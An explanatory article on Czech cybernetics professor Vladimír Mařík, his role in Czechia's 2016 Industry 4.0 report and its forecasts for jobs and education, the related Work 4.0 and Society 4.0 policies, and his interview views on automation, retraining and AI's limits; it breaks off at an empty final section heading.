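# Vladimír Mařík on AI, automation and the future of work in Czechia

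## Who is Vladimír Mařík, and why did automation become a national question in Czechia?

Vladimír Mařík is a Czech professor of cybernetics, the science of control and feedback in machines and other systems. He founded the Czech Institute of Informatics, Robotics and Cybernetics (CIIRC) at the Czech Technical University in Prague. He led the large team that wrote the Czech state's 2016 report on Industry 4.0, a German term for linking machines, data and artificial intelligence (AI) across production. He also ran a software company, CertiCon, for years. Mařík speaks about automation and work as a researcher, an adviser to the state and a businessman, and these roles have often overlapped.

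### Career and interests

Mařík graduated from the Czech Technical University in 1975 and became a professor of technical cybernetics in 1990, according to a CV published by the Technology Agency of the Czech Republic (TA ČR, 2020), a state funder of applied research whose research council he sat on. He specialises in AI for automatic control and decision support, with a focus on factories. This includes software that plans and schedules production, and expert systems, which apply the rules of human specialists to tasks such as finding faults. In 1993 he founded a Prague research centre for Rockwell Automation, an American maker of industrial control equipment, and ran it until 2009. He holds five US patents, and in 2017 the Czech president gave him a state medal for science.

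At the university he put together a department of cybernetics in 1999 and headed it until 2013, when he became the first director of CIIRC. Before that, more than twenty small teams at the university had worked on AI separately, he said in *Vladimír Mařík in interview Hovory Tatiany Čabákové, Český Rozhlas*. He explained in CIIRC's *Interview with the Scientific Director prof. Vladimír Mařík* that the new institute was meant mainly to join good research to useful results. Its building in Prague's Dejvice district cost about 1.5 billion crowns, according to Kierová (2017), in *On Tuesday, the building of the CIIRC CTU institute will be officially*. The Czech president and prime minister attended the opening in May 2017, which ČTK's *In Prague's Dejvice, the building of the CIIRC CTU institute has been* (2017) linked to the government's priority of digitising industry.

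Thirteen months later, on 4 June 2018, the university's rector, Vojtěch Petráček, dismissed Mařík as director, citing mutual conflicts and accusing him of fuelling quarrels between parts of the university, according to ICT Revue's *Vladimír Mařík odvolán z pozice ředitele institutu informatiky, robotiky a kybernetiky* (2018). The fullest newspaper account, Skoupá's *Proti odvolání průkopníka robotizace Maříka se postavila stovka zaměstnanců jeho institutu* (2018), summarises a statement in which the rector said that Mařík was not a team player and had spread untrue information about a threat to CIIRC. Czech Television had just broadcast a documentary in which Mařík complained that an envious academic senate had not given the institute a single crown that year. When Skoupá asked him about this, he said the university's contribution was in the millions of crowns. Petráček disliked the film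 but denied that it was among his reasons for the dismissal.

More than half of the institute's roughly 200 employees signed a protest, and two resigned. CIIRC (2018) counted the prime minister, the education minister and the Confederation of Industry among Mařík's public supporters. Opinion inside the university was more divided. Michal Pěchouček, a professor at the electrical engineering faculty, told Skoupá that it was false to portray the university as a fossil that had sacked the head of its one modern workplace. Prime Minister Andrej Babiš wrote on Facebook that he had taken an interest in the case since June, but acknowledged that the rector had the right to dismiss a director. Hlaváč (2018), who represented CIIRC in the academic senate, copied the post to a university discussion forum. The two sides settled on 31 October 2018, after what CIIRC described as five months of negotiation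 with government help. The institute gained more independence, Ondřej Velek became director, and Mařík took the new post of scientific director, which he still held in January 2026 (CIIRC, 2026).

A prime minister spent months on a personnel matter at one university institute, which suggests how close Mařík was to government. In 2018 he also sat on the government's Council for Research, Development and Innovation.

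Mařík also co-founded the firm CertiCon in 1996 and became its chairman and executive director in 2010, according to CertiCon's *prof. Ing. Vladimír Mařík, DrSc., dr. h. c*. In 2016 the firm had about 300 employees and revenue of more than half a billion crowns, mostly from foreign multinationals, Skoupá reported. She also described unease among academics about the unclear boundary between the company and the science. Pavel Ripka, then dean of the electrical engineering faculty, objected that he knew too little about a firm that worked with his faculty on many projects. Mařík replied that he was open about it and that contracts protected the know-how. The rector said the business had nothing to do with the dismissal.

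In March 2025 the American company HTEC (2025) announced that it had acquired CertiCon, whose 350 experts worked in medical technology, industrial production and automotive engineering. The sellers were private individuals, according to *Czech Republic* (2025), a notice from Schoenherr, the law firm that advised HTEC. CertiCon's web page *Aleš Navrátil* now lists another man as chairman, so Mařík no longer holds the post. He was chairman, however, throughout the period in which he led the 2016 report and the book that followed it.

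CIIRC has a stake in automation too. Mařík told Čabáková that it draws only 5% of the university's budget and that contracts from large industrial corporations supply much of the rest of its funding. He regretted that so little of the money came from Czech sources, which meant that the institute served Czech industry less than he had hoped. His institute and his company both stood to gain if manufacturers spent more on the technology he recommended, though this doesn't show that his judgements about work are wrong.

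### What Industry 4.0 means

The name implies three earlier industrial revolutions: steam power, then electricity and mass production, then electronics and computers. The fourth, in the account that Bunček, Czesaná and colleagues (2016), in *Národní iniciativa Průmysl 4.0*, gave the Czech government, turns production from separate automated units into one connected environment that adjusts itself continuously. (This is the 2016 report; Martin Bunček's name merely comes first in an alphabetical list of the team that Mařík led.)

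Suppose, for example, that a car plant buys a robot to weld doors. The robot repeats one programmed job, perhaps faster and more evenly than a person could. If a press earlier on the line breaks down, the robot stands idle, and if customers want a different door, an engineer has to reprogram it. The plant now has a better welding station, but it plans, supplies and repairs the line much as before.

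Under Industry 4.0, the door has a digital identity, with a record of what workers and machines have already done to it, its current state and the alternative routes by which it could be finished. Sensors, machines, parts and company software exchange data over internet protocols, including with suppliers outside the plant. If the press fails, the system can reroute the door. If an order changes, the machines reset themselves for the new part and driverless carts bring different components. The data also help predict breakdowns. Engineers first test the product and the production process as virtual models, and the plant can make small, customised batches efficiently. Bunček and colleagues called the building blocks of such a plant cyber-physical systems, meaning physical equipment joined to software that monitors and controls it.

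CIIRC has built a small version. At the institute's tenth anniversary, researchers made a model car on its trial production line, the Testbed for Industry 4.0, and linked in workplaces at other sites as needed, according to the Czech Technical University's *Ten years ago we gambled on AI, Industry 4.0 and multidisciplinarity* (2023). This demonstration for invited guests is evidence that the links can work, but little evidence of what they would cost or save in a commercial plant.

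The distinction matters for jobs because a single robot takes over tasks at one station, while a connected system can also take over some of the scheduling, stock control, inspection and maintenance planning that people do between stations. A connected system needs other people to design and maintain its connections. AI does much of this coordination, and Bunček and colleagues placed cybernetics and AI, Mařík's own discipline, at the intellectual and technological core of the change.

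### Why it weighed so heavily in Czechia

Manufacturing employed 24% of all Czech workers in 2014, a high share compared with small advanced economies, and 55% of those manufacturing workers were in technologically undemanding branches. Bunček and colleagues singled out these branches because they involve a lot of physical work, which will be the easiest for machines to replace. These branches therefore employed about 13% of all Czech workers, which is a measure of exposure in 2014 and not a forecast of job losses. Even in the more advanced branches, where the Czech share of workers was similar to that in richer countries, relatively few employees had university-level education. Bunček and colleagues concluded that Czech plants tended to do the lower-grade part of the work.

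Industry also accounted for a larger share of value added in Czechia than in any other European country. Cars, machinery, electrical equipment and electronics made up about 70% of exports. The authors saw this as a strength because it kept technical knowledge alive in the workforce, but also as a vulnerability if too much of the industry remained in simple production.

Factory ownership complicated matters further. In the Czech branches of multinationals, development centres abroad usually dictated the technology, and the work in Czechia ranged from assembly with very little added value to sophisticated prototyping. Firms owned by financial groups put short-term results first. Their financial directors stayed about three years, and the authors found a complete lack of strategic decision-making. Firms run by their Czech owners were more willing to think ahead, but most were small or medium-sized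 suppliers to bigger companies and often learned of new technology only through their customers. A Czech government could therefore encourage automation, but foreign head offices would make many of the decisions.

Czechia also had reason to hurry. Advanced economies were using new technology to regain control of the whole chain of production, and global firms were rethinking where to put their factories. Highly automated plants need few workers, so lower wages are a weaker reason to build them in Czechia. Bunček and colleagues wrote that the advantages that then attracted companies to the country would lose their value. They cited an index by the consultancy Roland Berger that put Czechia among the "traditionalists", countries with a solid industrial base but below-average readiness for the change.

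Employers had a more immediate worry that they could not find enough workers. In February 2016 the Confederation of Industry polled nearly 200 company representatives. Up to 70% of manufacturing firms hoped that Industry 4.0 would raise productivity, and almost a quarter of companies saw it as a way to deal with the labour shortage, above all in technical occupations, according to Svaz průmyslu a dopravy ČR's *Česká cesta Průmyslu 4.0* (2016). The poll recorded the views of employers, not those of workers, who could see the same machines as a threat.

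### How the 2016 report came about

Germany was the model for the Czech initiative. The German government presented a first vision at the Hanover trade fair in 2011 and launched a national platform two years later. In Czechia, business started the push. By its own account, the Confederation of Industry began a systematic campaign with the Czech-German chamber of commerce in January 2015. In August the government approved an action plan for the digital market, which gave the Ministry of Industry and Trade and the confederation the joint task of preparing an initiative. The minister, Jan Mládek, presented a short first text at the Brno engineering fair on 15 September. Svaz průmyslu a dopravy ČR's *Průmysl 4.0 startuje v České republice* (2015) welcomed the presentation as the start of a national debate.

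Mařík's team then expanded that text to nearly 200 pages with 158 recommendations, and Mládek received the result on 3 February 2016. The ministry had commissioned the report, but more than 80 experts wrote it without pay. People from the confederation helped lead five of the eleven working groups and, by its own estimate, helped write almost half of the material.

The steering team had eleven members. Besides Mařík, it included the dean of the university's mechanical engineering faculty, the head of Siemens in Czechia, two leading figures from the Electrotechnical Association and a manager from the Confederation of Industry. The Technology Agency and CzechInvest, the state's investment agency, had one member each. Two came from the National Training Fund, which works on employment and education, and one was an independent consultant. Nobody represented a trade union, and the long list of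 co-authors includes four people from the electronics manufacturer Foxconn but no union official. Bunček and colleagues noted that the German platform did include unions. The Czech government had, however, consulted both employers and unions on the 2015 action plan.

Mařík led the project, but each chapter is credited to the people who wrote it. Eduard Palíšek of Siemens and two colleagues wrote the one that defines Industry 4.0. Six others, including Miroslava Kopicová and Věra Czesaná of the National Training Fund and the economist Daniel Munich, wrote the chapter on the labour market. Its forecasts are primarily theirs, so Mařík's interviews are a better guide to his personal opinions.

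Mařík's institute had a stake in the recommendations on research. These included a network of national centres, as well as testbeds, which are trial lines where firms could try out new methods. By August 2016 the university was already preparing such a line with German companies.

The cabinet approved the initiative submitted by the ministry on 24 August 2016, according to CIIRC's *The Czech Government approved the National Initiative Industry 4.0* (2016). The next day, Chancellor Angela Merkel visited the Czech Technical University with Prime Minister Bohuslav Sobotka and watched the university sign a cooperation agreement with the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, according to the Government of the Czech Republic's *Prime Minister Sobotka and Chancellor Merkel attend a discussion* (2016).

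The text had changed on its way through the ministries. The later version, *Iniciativa Průmysl 4.0*, dropped the word "national" from its title and added two opening essays. One sets out economic policy. The other begins with a scene from *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's 1920 play about artificial workers, and argues that people must steer the new technology and think through its effects on society. The initiative still had no timetable. On the day of the cabinet vote, Svaz průmyslu a dopravy ČR's *TZ SP ČR k návštěvě německé kancléřky* repeated the employers' demand for an implementation plan.

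### The books of 2016 and 2024

A book based on the team's work, *Industry 4.0 – A Vision for the Czech Republic*, had meanwhile come out in June 2016, according to *Kulatý stůl Národního konventu o EU Společnost 4.0* (Šamanová, 2016). The confederation had planned the book as a shorter version for a wider professional readership.

Its successor, *Industry 4.0 – The Basis of the Czech Republic's Economic Transformation*, appeared in September 2024. Mařík headed the project with Robert Keil, director of the National Centre for Industry 4.0, and 76 authors contributed. The Czech Technical University (2024) presented it as a response to the covid-19 pandemic, geopolitical shocks, Germany's economic troubles and growing EU demands on climate and reporting. The publication describes Czechia as stuck in the middle-income trap, meaning that it has outgrown cheap production but has not caught up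 with the richest economies. It calls for better education and research, less subcontracting, and more finished Czech products sold directly to the final customer.

The motto of the 2016 report, quoted from a magazine article, was that Czechs should not miss the train and should build on their comparative advantage in manufacturing. In 2024 Mařík said that "our economic model needs a fundamental change". He still sees automation as the remedy, but he now criticises the country's role as a supplier to other companies' brands as much as its old-fashioned factories.

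The argument has changed more than the people making it. Five of those who led chapters in 2024 (Palíšek, Kopicová, Czesaná, Jiří Holoubek and Tereza Šamanová) had served on the steering team with Mařík in 2016. According to the university's announcement, the ideas of Industry 4.0 have become more important since then. That may well be true, but it is largely the original advocates' judgement of their own programme.

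## What did the 2016 report expect for jobs and schools, and what are Work 4.0 and Society 4.0?

The 2016 report covers jobs in chapter 8 and education in chapter 9, and neither chapter names Mařík as an author. Miroslava Kopicová, Věra Czesaná, Tomáš Sirovátka, Zdeňka Matoušková, Daniel Munich and Miloš Rathouský wrote the chapter on jobs. They expected automation to remove many low-skilled jobs but declined to estimate how many. They thought much depended on how quickly Czechia retrained people and created other work. They also recommended that the Czech Labour Ministry use a German policy paper called Work 4.0 as a model. A Czech study with the same label appeared before the end of the year.

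### Which jobs would go first

Kopicová and her co-authors wrote that robots were already taking over routine work that requires few qualifications, and they thought some skilled work was at risk as well. Once engineers can break a task down into standard steps, a machine can do it, and better sensors, speech recognition and cheaper data processing keep increasing the number of such tasks. They thought the safest jobs were those that require high qualifications, invention or empathy, and those in which people want to deal with another person, such as health care, social work, management and negotiation.

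The 2016 report said that low-skilled jobs in industry would certainly decline, but that one could "for now rather only speculate" about how many would be lost in Czechia as a whole. It was just as unclear where new jobs would appear.

Kopicová and her co-authors warned that other industries might no longer absorb most of the workers whom technology displaces. In the past, machines pushed people out of some industries, but rising productivity created work for most of them in others. The co-authors cited American figures on productivity and employment which suggested that since 2000 technology had been able to replace a far wider range of activities than before. They also reported the opposite view, that such warnings are based on too narrow a view of technology and leave out how occupations adapt and how new technology creates jobs indirectly.

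### Two estimates and their weaknesses

The chapter's most alarming claim is that automation threatened up to 50% of jobs in traditional industries. It cites a 2013 study by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, but gives no date by which this might happen. Frey and Osborne had examined how susceptible American occupations were to computerisation, not how many workers employers would replace. That also depends on what the machine costs, what the worker earns and whether customers will accept the change.

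The second estimate came from a study of digitisation and the labour market that Chmelař and colleagues at the Czech Government Office published in December 2015. They applied risk coefficients for groups of occupations in the United States to the same groups in Czechia. They concluded that digitisation would destroy more jobs than it created over the next 15 to 20 years. The most exposed groups were clerks who process numerical data, general office staff, and drivers of cars and motorcycles. The least exposed were managers in retail and wholesale, doctors, and specialised nurses and midwives.

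This method assumes that a Czech clerk does much the same work as an American one. Kopicová and her co-authors pointed out this problem and added that the study covered only a narrow idea of digitisation. Chmelař's team had described its results as material for discussion. None of the three most exposed groups works on a factory floor, although factories were the 2016 report's main concern. The study therefore offers little evidence about what would happen to a welder or an assembly worker if a plant adopted Industry 4.0.

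### Why the change might be slow

Kopicová and her co-authors did not expect robots to spread on a mass scale within the next few years. Czech wages were still low compared with those in advanced countries, so replacing a Czech worker with a machine saved less money. That saving grows as wages rise. *Člověk a stroj* (2017), a handbook published by the Czech-Moravian Confederation of Trade Unions (ČMKOS), notes that earlier industrial revolutions took decades, partly because hired labour was often much cheaper than the new equipment.

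Demographic change was the other factor expected to limit unemployment. The Czech Statistical Office expected the population aged 15 to 64 to fall by 706,000 between 2012 and 2030, while the total population would shrink by only about 109,000. With fewer people looking for work, the country could lose jobs without unemployment rising by as much. The smaller workforce doesn't slow automation and may even speed it up, since the report presented technology as a way to replace the missing workers.

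However, the two numbers can't simply be subtracted, because a redundant warehouse worker can't take over a retiring toolmaker's job without training, even though the two cancel out in the national total.

### Where new work would come from

Some of the new jobs would be technical. The chapter lists data analysts, cybersecurity specialists, people who connect different computer systems, and designers who combine mechanical engineering with electronics and cybernetics. Automated plants would also need skilled staff to find and repair faults, since no system runs for long without one.

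As evidence, the 2016 report cited a Boston Consulting Group forecast for Germany. It predicted a fairly marked rise in German manufacturing employment over ten years, with the fastest growth, up to 0.9% a year, in mechanical engineering. Carmakers, which already used many robots, would add few jobs, and light industry would lose some. The forecast is weaker evidence for Czechia than it appears, because the largest gains were expected among German firms that build the new machines, whereas Czech industry relies heavily on cars and would buy much of its equipment.

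The 2016 report pointed to services as a major potential source of jobs. Relative to total employment, Czechia had about two fifths fewer people working in health and social care than advanced EU countries, and about a quarter fewer in culture, recreation and sport. An ageing population would need more care. Recycling, water management and other environmental work could also provide jobs.

The state would have to pay for many of these jobs, and the chapter makes the expansion of public services conditional on public money. It also proposes lowering taxes and social insurance payments on labour to encourage hiring, and suggests making up the lost revenue by taxing consumption, property or financial transactions, or by collecting taxes better. The government would therefore have to cut one of its main sources of income while hiring more carers and teachers. This could work, but it depended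 on political decisions about taxes and spending that had little to do with automation.

Even people who found new work might earn less. The report described a possible "polarisation" of the labour market, in which demand grows for highly qualified specialists and low-skilled workers but shrinks for those in between. People who lost mid-level jobs would often move into lower-paid service work and compete with less qualified people, some of whom might drop out of work altogether. This pattern had begun to show in the United States, but the report noted that other researchers considered it less typical of more regulated economies such as the Netherlands and Scandinavia. It did not say which group Czechia would resemble.

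### The case for retraining

The chapter's main remedy for job displacement was retraining adults for different occupations. In 2014 only 9% of Czechs aged 25 to 64 took part in further education, compared with a quarter in Finland, and the gap was not closing.

Czech employers, however, trained more of their staff than employers anywhere else in the EU. In 2010, 61% of all employees and 65% of those in industry took part in company courses. EU subsidies had helped to pay for these courses, and Kopicová and her co-authors were unsure about their content and quality. Company courses also don't solve the problem of displacement, because a car plant that gains from teaching welders to operate a new robot has little reason to train them to work in a hospital.

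The 2016 report therefore proposed that the state forecast which occupations were most at risk and which ones displaced workers could realistically enter. Job centres would use the forecasts to advise people and send them on suitable courses, ideally prepared before the old jobs disappeared. Universities, which played little part in adult education, would offer more of it, including online. Publicly funded courses would have to meet stricter standards, and the self-employed and part-time workers would get better access to them. The report grouped these measures under "flexicurity", a policy that makes it easier to move between jobs while protecting people's income and social rights.

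### Schools and universities

Michael Valášek wrote chapter 9 with eight co-authors, including Kopicová. They argued that schools had to start changing at once, however fast Industry 4.0 arrived, because changes in education take a long time to have an effect.

Valášek and his co-authors criticised secondary schools for offering almost 300 narrow fields of study when more than half of graduates worked in a different field soon after leaving school. They proposed fewer fields, a broader general education (above all for apprentices) and more practical training in companies, where pupils could use current equipment. They also wanted academic secondary schools to let pupils design and carry out real experiments, and said teachers would need better pay and support.

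They also disagreed with recent government policy. The education ministry's plan for 2011 to 2015 had aimed to admit no more than 68% of pupils to courses ending in the *maturita*, the school-leaving exam that allows pupils to apply to university. Valášek and his co-authors thought restricting access was neither necessary nor sensible. They feared that standardised entrance tests would hurt children from less supportive homes, and wanted schools to reduce the early sorting of pupils into different tracks.

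The 2016 report recommended making mathematics compulsory in the *maturita*, which fits poorly with its other recommendations. It acknowledged that nobody knew how a uniform exam affected some groups of pupils. Those who failed could end up with only a basic education, which would put them among the people most exposed to automation. The report therefore asked the state to monitor the results carefully.

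The 2016 report recommended new degree programmes built around cybernetics, robotics, automation and AI, plus at least one overview course on Industry 4.0 in every technical field. Students of law, economics, the humanities and the arts would take courses suited to their subjects. But lecturers first had to learn the material themselves, and its authors thought this knowledge would come from research, so they concluded that the state should fund research on Industry 4.0 first. The reasoning is plausible, but most of them were professors or associate professors, so their own institutions stood to gain. They conceded that leading companies appeared to know more about the subject than universities taught, and predicted, without much evidence, that this would soon be reversed.

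### Work 4.0

The Czech label Work 4.0 (*Práce 4.0*) follows a German one. Near the end of chapter 8, Kopicová and her co-authors wrote that the Labour Ministry needed its own well-founded idea about employment, and named the German labour ministry's discussion paper, Work 4.0, as an inspiration. In December 2016 the Czech Labour Ministry published a counterpart, *Iniciativa práce 4.0* (2016), a study by Národní vzdělávací fond (the National Training Fund). Kopicová and Czesaná worked at the fund, so the study continued both the subject and the thinking of chapter 8.

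In the study, the label covers the effect of new technology on the demand for labour, adult education, the groups most at risk, and working conditions in a broad sense, including family life, health and jobs for people with disabilities. An appendix covers unconditional basic income. The study expected the permanent employment contract to stop being the standard form of work, with more people working from home or through online platforms. It described these newer forms as still marginal, and their effects on social insurance and health as mostly hypotheses.

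The study was less alarming about job losses than the sources behind chapter 8. Národní vzdělávací fond complained that the media repeated foreign forecasts that nobody had checked against Czech conditions, and called for the American-based estimates to be tested on Czech data. It preferred an estimate from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that over 20 years automation would put 10% of Czech jobs at high risk and substantially change another 35%. The fund translated this into about 408,000 jobs at high risk and 1.4 million changed. The distinction is useful because most occupations mix routine tasks with others, so an accountant whose software enters the invoices may still have a job, but with different tasks.

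The fund also estimated the balance between workers and jobs in 2029. Compared with 2015, about 400,000 fewer people aged 20 to 64 would be looking for work, and there would be about 420,000 fewer jobs. That would leave a small surplus of workers, but both numbers are uncertain, and a modest error in either would turn the surplus into a shortage. The fund called the comparison simple and warned that a mismatch of skills could cause problems even if the totals matched.

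It then estimated how many workers services could absorb. If Czechia staffed its health, social and education services as well as the older EU members did, it would need about 205,000 more workers. Child care, household help, leisure and similar commercial services could add up to 27,000. Together these jobs would equal a little more than half of the 408,000 at high risk, and most of them again depend on public budgets. These figures are rough. The fund's percentages imply a workforce of about 4.1 million in the estimate of jobs at risk, but about 4.9 million in the estimate for public services.

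According to the study, older people, women and people with little education faced the greatest difficulties. Only about 2% of people with little education took part in further training, while the rate among university graduates was eight to ten times higher. This is a serious problem for a strategy that relies on retraining, because few of the people most likely to need it take part.

The study also reported that foreign-controlled companies employed 46% of workers in manufacturing and 82% of those who made motor vehicles. The fund expected German investors to keep coming if they could find enough technically educated people, and thought some might move more development work to their Czech branches.

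The ministry (MPSV) turned the study's themes into tasks in its action plan, *Akcni plan prace 4.0*. The plan gave the ministry and the head office of the national Labour Office until 2019 to broaden the range of retraining courses. The new courses were to cover general abilities such as logical thinking, communication and foreign languages, along with the lasting principles of a trade. This was sensible if nobody could predict which specific skills employers would want in ten years.

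The ministry (MPSV) later cited more dramatic numbers on its website. It cited the consultancy PwC for the claim that automation could replace up to 40% of the workforce within fifteen years, and the OECD's 2017 outlook for the claim that almost half of Czech jobs would disappear or change by 2035. The OECD claim may well agree with the study's 10%, though it sounds much worse, because 10% of jobs at high risk and 35% changed add up to 45%.

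### Society 4.0

Society 4.0 (*Společnost 4.0*) is a wider and looser term. It has no recorded inventor, but it was in use by 2016, when Tereza Šamanová, a member of Mařík's steering team, wrote a paper for a round table with that title. The government then adopted it. According to *Analysis of National Initiatives for Digitising Industry* (Lazaro, 2017), the Industry 4.0 initiative opened a broad discussion of economic and social consequences, which led to the Alliance Society 4.0. The Ministry of Industry and Trade set up the alliance to bring experts and policymakers together. The cabinet dealt with it in a resolution on 15 February 2017, which *Usneseni c 629 2018* (Vláda ČR, 2018) later amended.

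An Action Plan for Society 4.0 followed in September 2017. The joint council of government, employers and unions (Rada hospodářské a sociální dohody ČR) had it on the agenda for its 18 September meeting, according to the minutes, *Záznam ze zasedání 139. Plenární schůze Rady hospodářské a sociální dohody ČR* (2017). The unions thus had a formal place in this discussion, though they had none on the steering team of the 2016 report.

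Work 4.0 became one part of the action plan, under education and the labour market. Much of Society 4.0 had little to do with jobs, as other parts of the plan covered transport and internet networks, cybersecurity, start-ups, space technology and television broadcasting. Lazaro put the funding for digital skills at 5.78 billion euros, mostly from EU structural funds. This was the size of existing programmes the plan could draw on, not new money for retraining.

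Unions also adopted the "4.0" vocabulary. The 2017 handbook was part of a project called "Industry, education, work, society 4.0", which the state funded through the Labour Ministry. In it, ČMKOS described the fourth industrial revolution as a change for the whole of society and largely accepted the official argument that companies that ignored the new technology would gradually become unable to compete. It also warned that people with low qualifications could lose their jobs and that the new jobs would require more education.

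There is no evidence that Mařík coined the terms "Work 4.0" or "Society 4.0" or adopted either as his own. Ministries, the National Training Fund and the unions brought them into policy.

Society 4.0 did not last long as an official name. In April 2018, Kruliš (2018) asked in *Digital New Deal* whether the "4.0" label had become overused, and listed eight Czech strategies and bodies from the "4.0" period. A new government had taken office and promised to carry out Industry 4.0 and to prepare an analysis of how robots might affect Czech manufacturing, a question chapter 8 had left open two years earlier. But Kruliš suggested that the government had shifted its attention from long-term planning to specific, urgent problems. It had abolished the post of digital coordinator and divided the work among officials at three ministries.

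In late 2018 the cabinet changed the alliance's structure to fit its new programme, Digital Czechia. Digitální Česko's *Digitalni ekonomika a spolecnost* (2020) kept that structure but renamed it the Alliance for the Digital Economy and Society. The unions kept the older term, Society 4.0, which ČMKOS's *Soucasny stav realizace soc. dialogu ve Spolecnosti 4.0 v CR* (2024) uses for the public policies that strengthen or soften the effects of the fourth industrial revolution on society. The confederation wanted unions to keep a key role in those policies and to extend collective bargaining to workers' control over their personal data and to people who work through digital platforms.

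## What does Mařík himself say about jobs, retraining and schools?

Mařík expects automation to change many jobs but not to leave large numbers of people out of work. He explained this most fully in interviews in August 2018 and March 2024. Both times he said that people would simply retrain, but he offered little evidence. He was much more critical of Czech universities, which he thinks neglect their most talented students.

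### The 2018 interview

In *Zničí nás roboti?* ("Will robots destroy us?"), Bendová (2018) interviewed Mařík for the weekly magazine Reflex two months after the rector dismissed him as director of CIIRC. She mainly asked whether machines might one day rival people or rule over them. She then said robots would reportedly soon replace 40% of jobs, and asked what people would do. She named no source for the figure, and Mařík neither disputed it nor asked how soon this would happen.

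He told readers not to believe "alarming reports" that robots will take people's work. He said that either people would do something else, or everyone would have 40% more free time because more people would share the remaining work. Those who changed occupation would "simply retrain" and move to work that still needed a human touch, in services, hospitals, care for the elderly, education, culture and entertainment.

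As evidence, he said that Czech companies were already introducing robots on a fairly large scale and asked Bendová, rhetorically, whether she could see any queues of unemployed workers. This was a fair point about 2018, but it is weak evidence about a future in which 40% of jobs disappear. A few thousand redundant welders can find other work quickly when employers are short of staff, but two fifths of the workforce could not count on doing so.

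Mařík blamed the spread of robots on trade unions' push for a higher minimum wage. This is plausible, because a machine that replaces the lowest-paid workers pays for itself sooner if their wages rise. The 2016 report predicted for the same reason that low Czech wages would slow automation. But Mařík gave no figures, and the labour shortage is at least as good an explanation. Companies that can't find workers buy machines and also raise pay to attract staff, so wages and the number of robots can rise together whatever the unions demand.

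If he was right about the minimum wage, his forecast is harder to believe, because robots would mostly replace the lowest-paid workers, many of whom have little education and are therefore the least likely to retrain.

Bendová asked whether people who can't keep up with new technology would become a lower class. Mařík replied that experts would set up the machines and users would need only a few taps and button presses, since otherwise the machines would not be worth buying. He addressed whether people will be able to use AI, but not what would help those whose employers no longer need them.

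The need for human contact may also protect jobs less than he suggested. In the same interview he said that at least half of Japanese robotics research was going into artificial pets to replace an old person's family and social robots meant to act partly as a partner. He disliked the idea of a nation of single people living with robots. But if some customers accept a machine as company, the number of care jobs depends on what people prefer and what they or the state will pay for.

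Mařík sounded more confident in the magazine interview than the 2016 report did. The report's chapter on jobs gave no estimate of the losses and made the growth of public services conditional on public money. He mentioned neither caveat, although he had led the team that wrote the report. A magazine interview does leave less room for caveats than a 200-page report.

### Sharing the remaining work

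Mařík didn't provide a calculation for the idea of shared work, but a simple example shows how it could affect hours and pay. If machines take over 40% of the work and everyone who now works 40 hours a week keeps a job, each person will work 16 hours less, or 24 hours a week. That gives people 40% more free time only if they had 40 hours of it a week before. Someone who earns 200 crowns an hour now makes 8,000 crowns a week before tax, and would make 4,800 at the same rate. To get back to 8,000, their hourly pay would have to rise by about 67%, to about 333 crowns.

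If a company produces as much as before and sells it at the same price, it could in principle pay the old weekly wage for 24 hours of work, since its income and wage bill would stay the same. But its owners would have paid for robots and gained nothing from them, and few would buy robots on those terms. Weekly pay could hold if the machines also increased output, or if the law or a collective agreement forced companies to pass on most of the gain.

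Without such pressure, a company with 100 workers would probably find it simpler to keep 60 of them full-time and dismiss the rest. Sharing work also requires people who can do each other's jobs. If software does most of the accounting but none of the welding, the accountants can't take on some of the welders' hours.

Mařík did not say who would receive the gain. He came closest when Bendová asked whether someone rich enough to buy all sorts of robots and chips might dominate everyone else. He thought this was not much of a fantasy, and said people could already use intelligent algorithms on the internet to get more money or influence at the expense of others. He didn't apply this to wages, where it matters just as much. Trade unions are the obvious organisations to bargain for a shorter week at the same pay, but his only comment about them was that they had driven companies to buy robots.

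### AI as a one-sided tool

Mařík was calm about jobs partly because he sees AI as a limited tool. He told Bendová that he distinguished real AI, such as the algorithms that control factory robots or find cancer cells in an image, from a "mystical" or "divine" AI that belongs in science fiction. A robot, he said, "will always be a one-sided tool". He said it will cook dinner or take notes at a conference if people program it well, but it will not be a complete being with real emotions.

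He accepted that machines were already stronger than people and calculated faster, but he thought it unrealistic "for many more centuries" that an artificial brain could replace the human one in every respect. One reason was that AI needs ever smaller chips, and he expected engineers to reach the scale of the atom in ten to fifteen years, after which processors could not get any smaller or faster. The other was that chips are lifeless, while consciousness seemed to him to depend on living matter and its ability to change and reproduce. He said that two chips can't produce a third the way two people combine their genes in a child.

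The claim about consciousness may be right, but it has no bearing on jobs, because software that imitates human thinking well enough can do the work. An employer who buys accounting software wants correct accounts and doesn't care whether the software feels anything. Mařík drew a similar distinction in *Budoucnost strojírenství* (2024), an engineering supplement to the business daily Hospodářské noviny, saying that AI dazzles people with an excellent imitation of human thinking, decision-making and communication but is not aware of what it does.

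His claim about ability now looks wrong. In early September 2026 the American company OpenAI announced that 10,000 of its AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps on their own) had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of building on his work and refusing him credit, and a month later it was still unclear who should get the prize, according to Český rozhlas' *Kdo bude v době AI objevitel* (2026). Even if Buckmaster is right, no programmer could have written out the whole solution in advance, because nobody knew it. In November the magazine Reflex, which had interviewed Mařík eight years earlier, described AI solving in hours and days problems on which the best minds had spent years (*Umělá inteligence válcuje matematiky*).

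The general-purpose models that do mathematics also write and program. According to CIIRC CTU, Jan Šedivý, whose CIIRC team Mařík had praised in 2018 for its chatbot, said in March 2026 that AI could now analyse data, write texts and help with programming, and that some professions might gradually disappear.

Mařík estimates that chips will reach their limit between 2028 and 2033. AI has already become far more capable, only partly because of smaller chips. By 2024 he was crediting the huge amounts of data that engineers use to build the models. He had also turned to a different physical limit, the electricity that AI and robots consume, and complained that Czechia was not building enough power plants for them. This limit could well affect jobs, because expensive electricity raises the cost of using machines instead of workers.

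Part of Mařík's view still holds, because solving equations doesn't show that a machine can wash a patient or calm a frightened child, and many of the jobs he expected people to move into involve this kind of work. But even a one-sided tool can replace a worker if it does enough of the tasks in the job. Mařík himself gave a good example, intelligent production planning, where there is no robot to see but the program saves a lot of human labour. He called this the true miracle of AI.

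Mařík was less relaxed about weapons. When Bendová asked him about killer robots, he said that people should stop and decide how much autonomy to allow machines.

### What changed in later interviews

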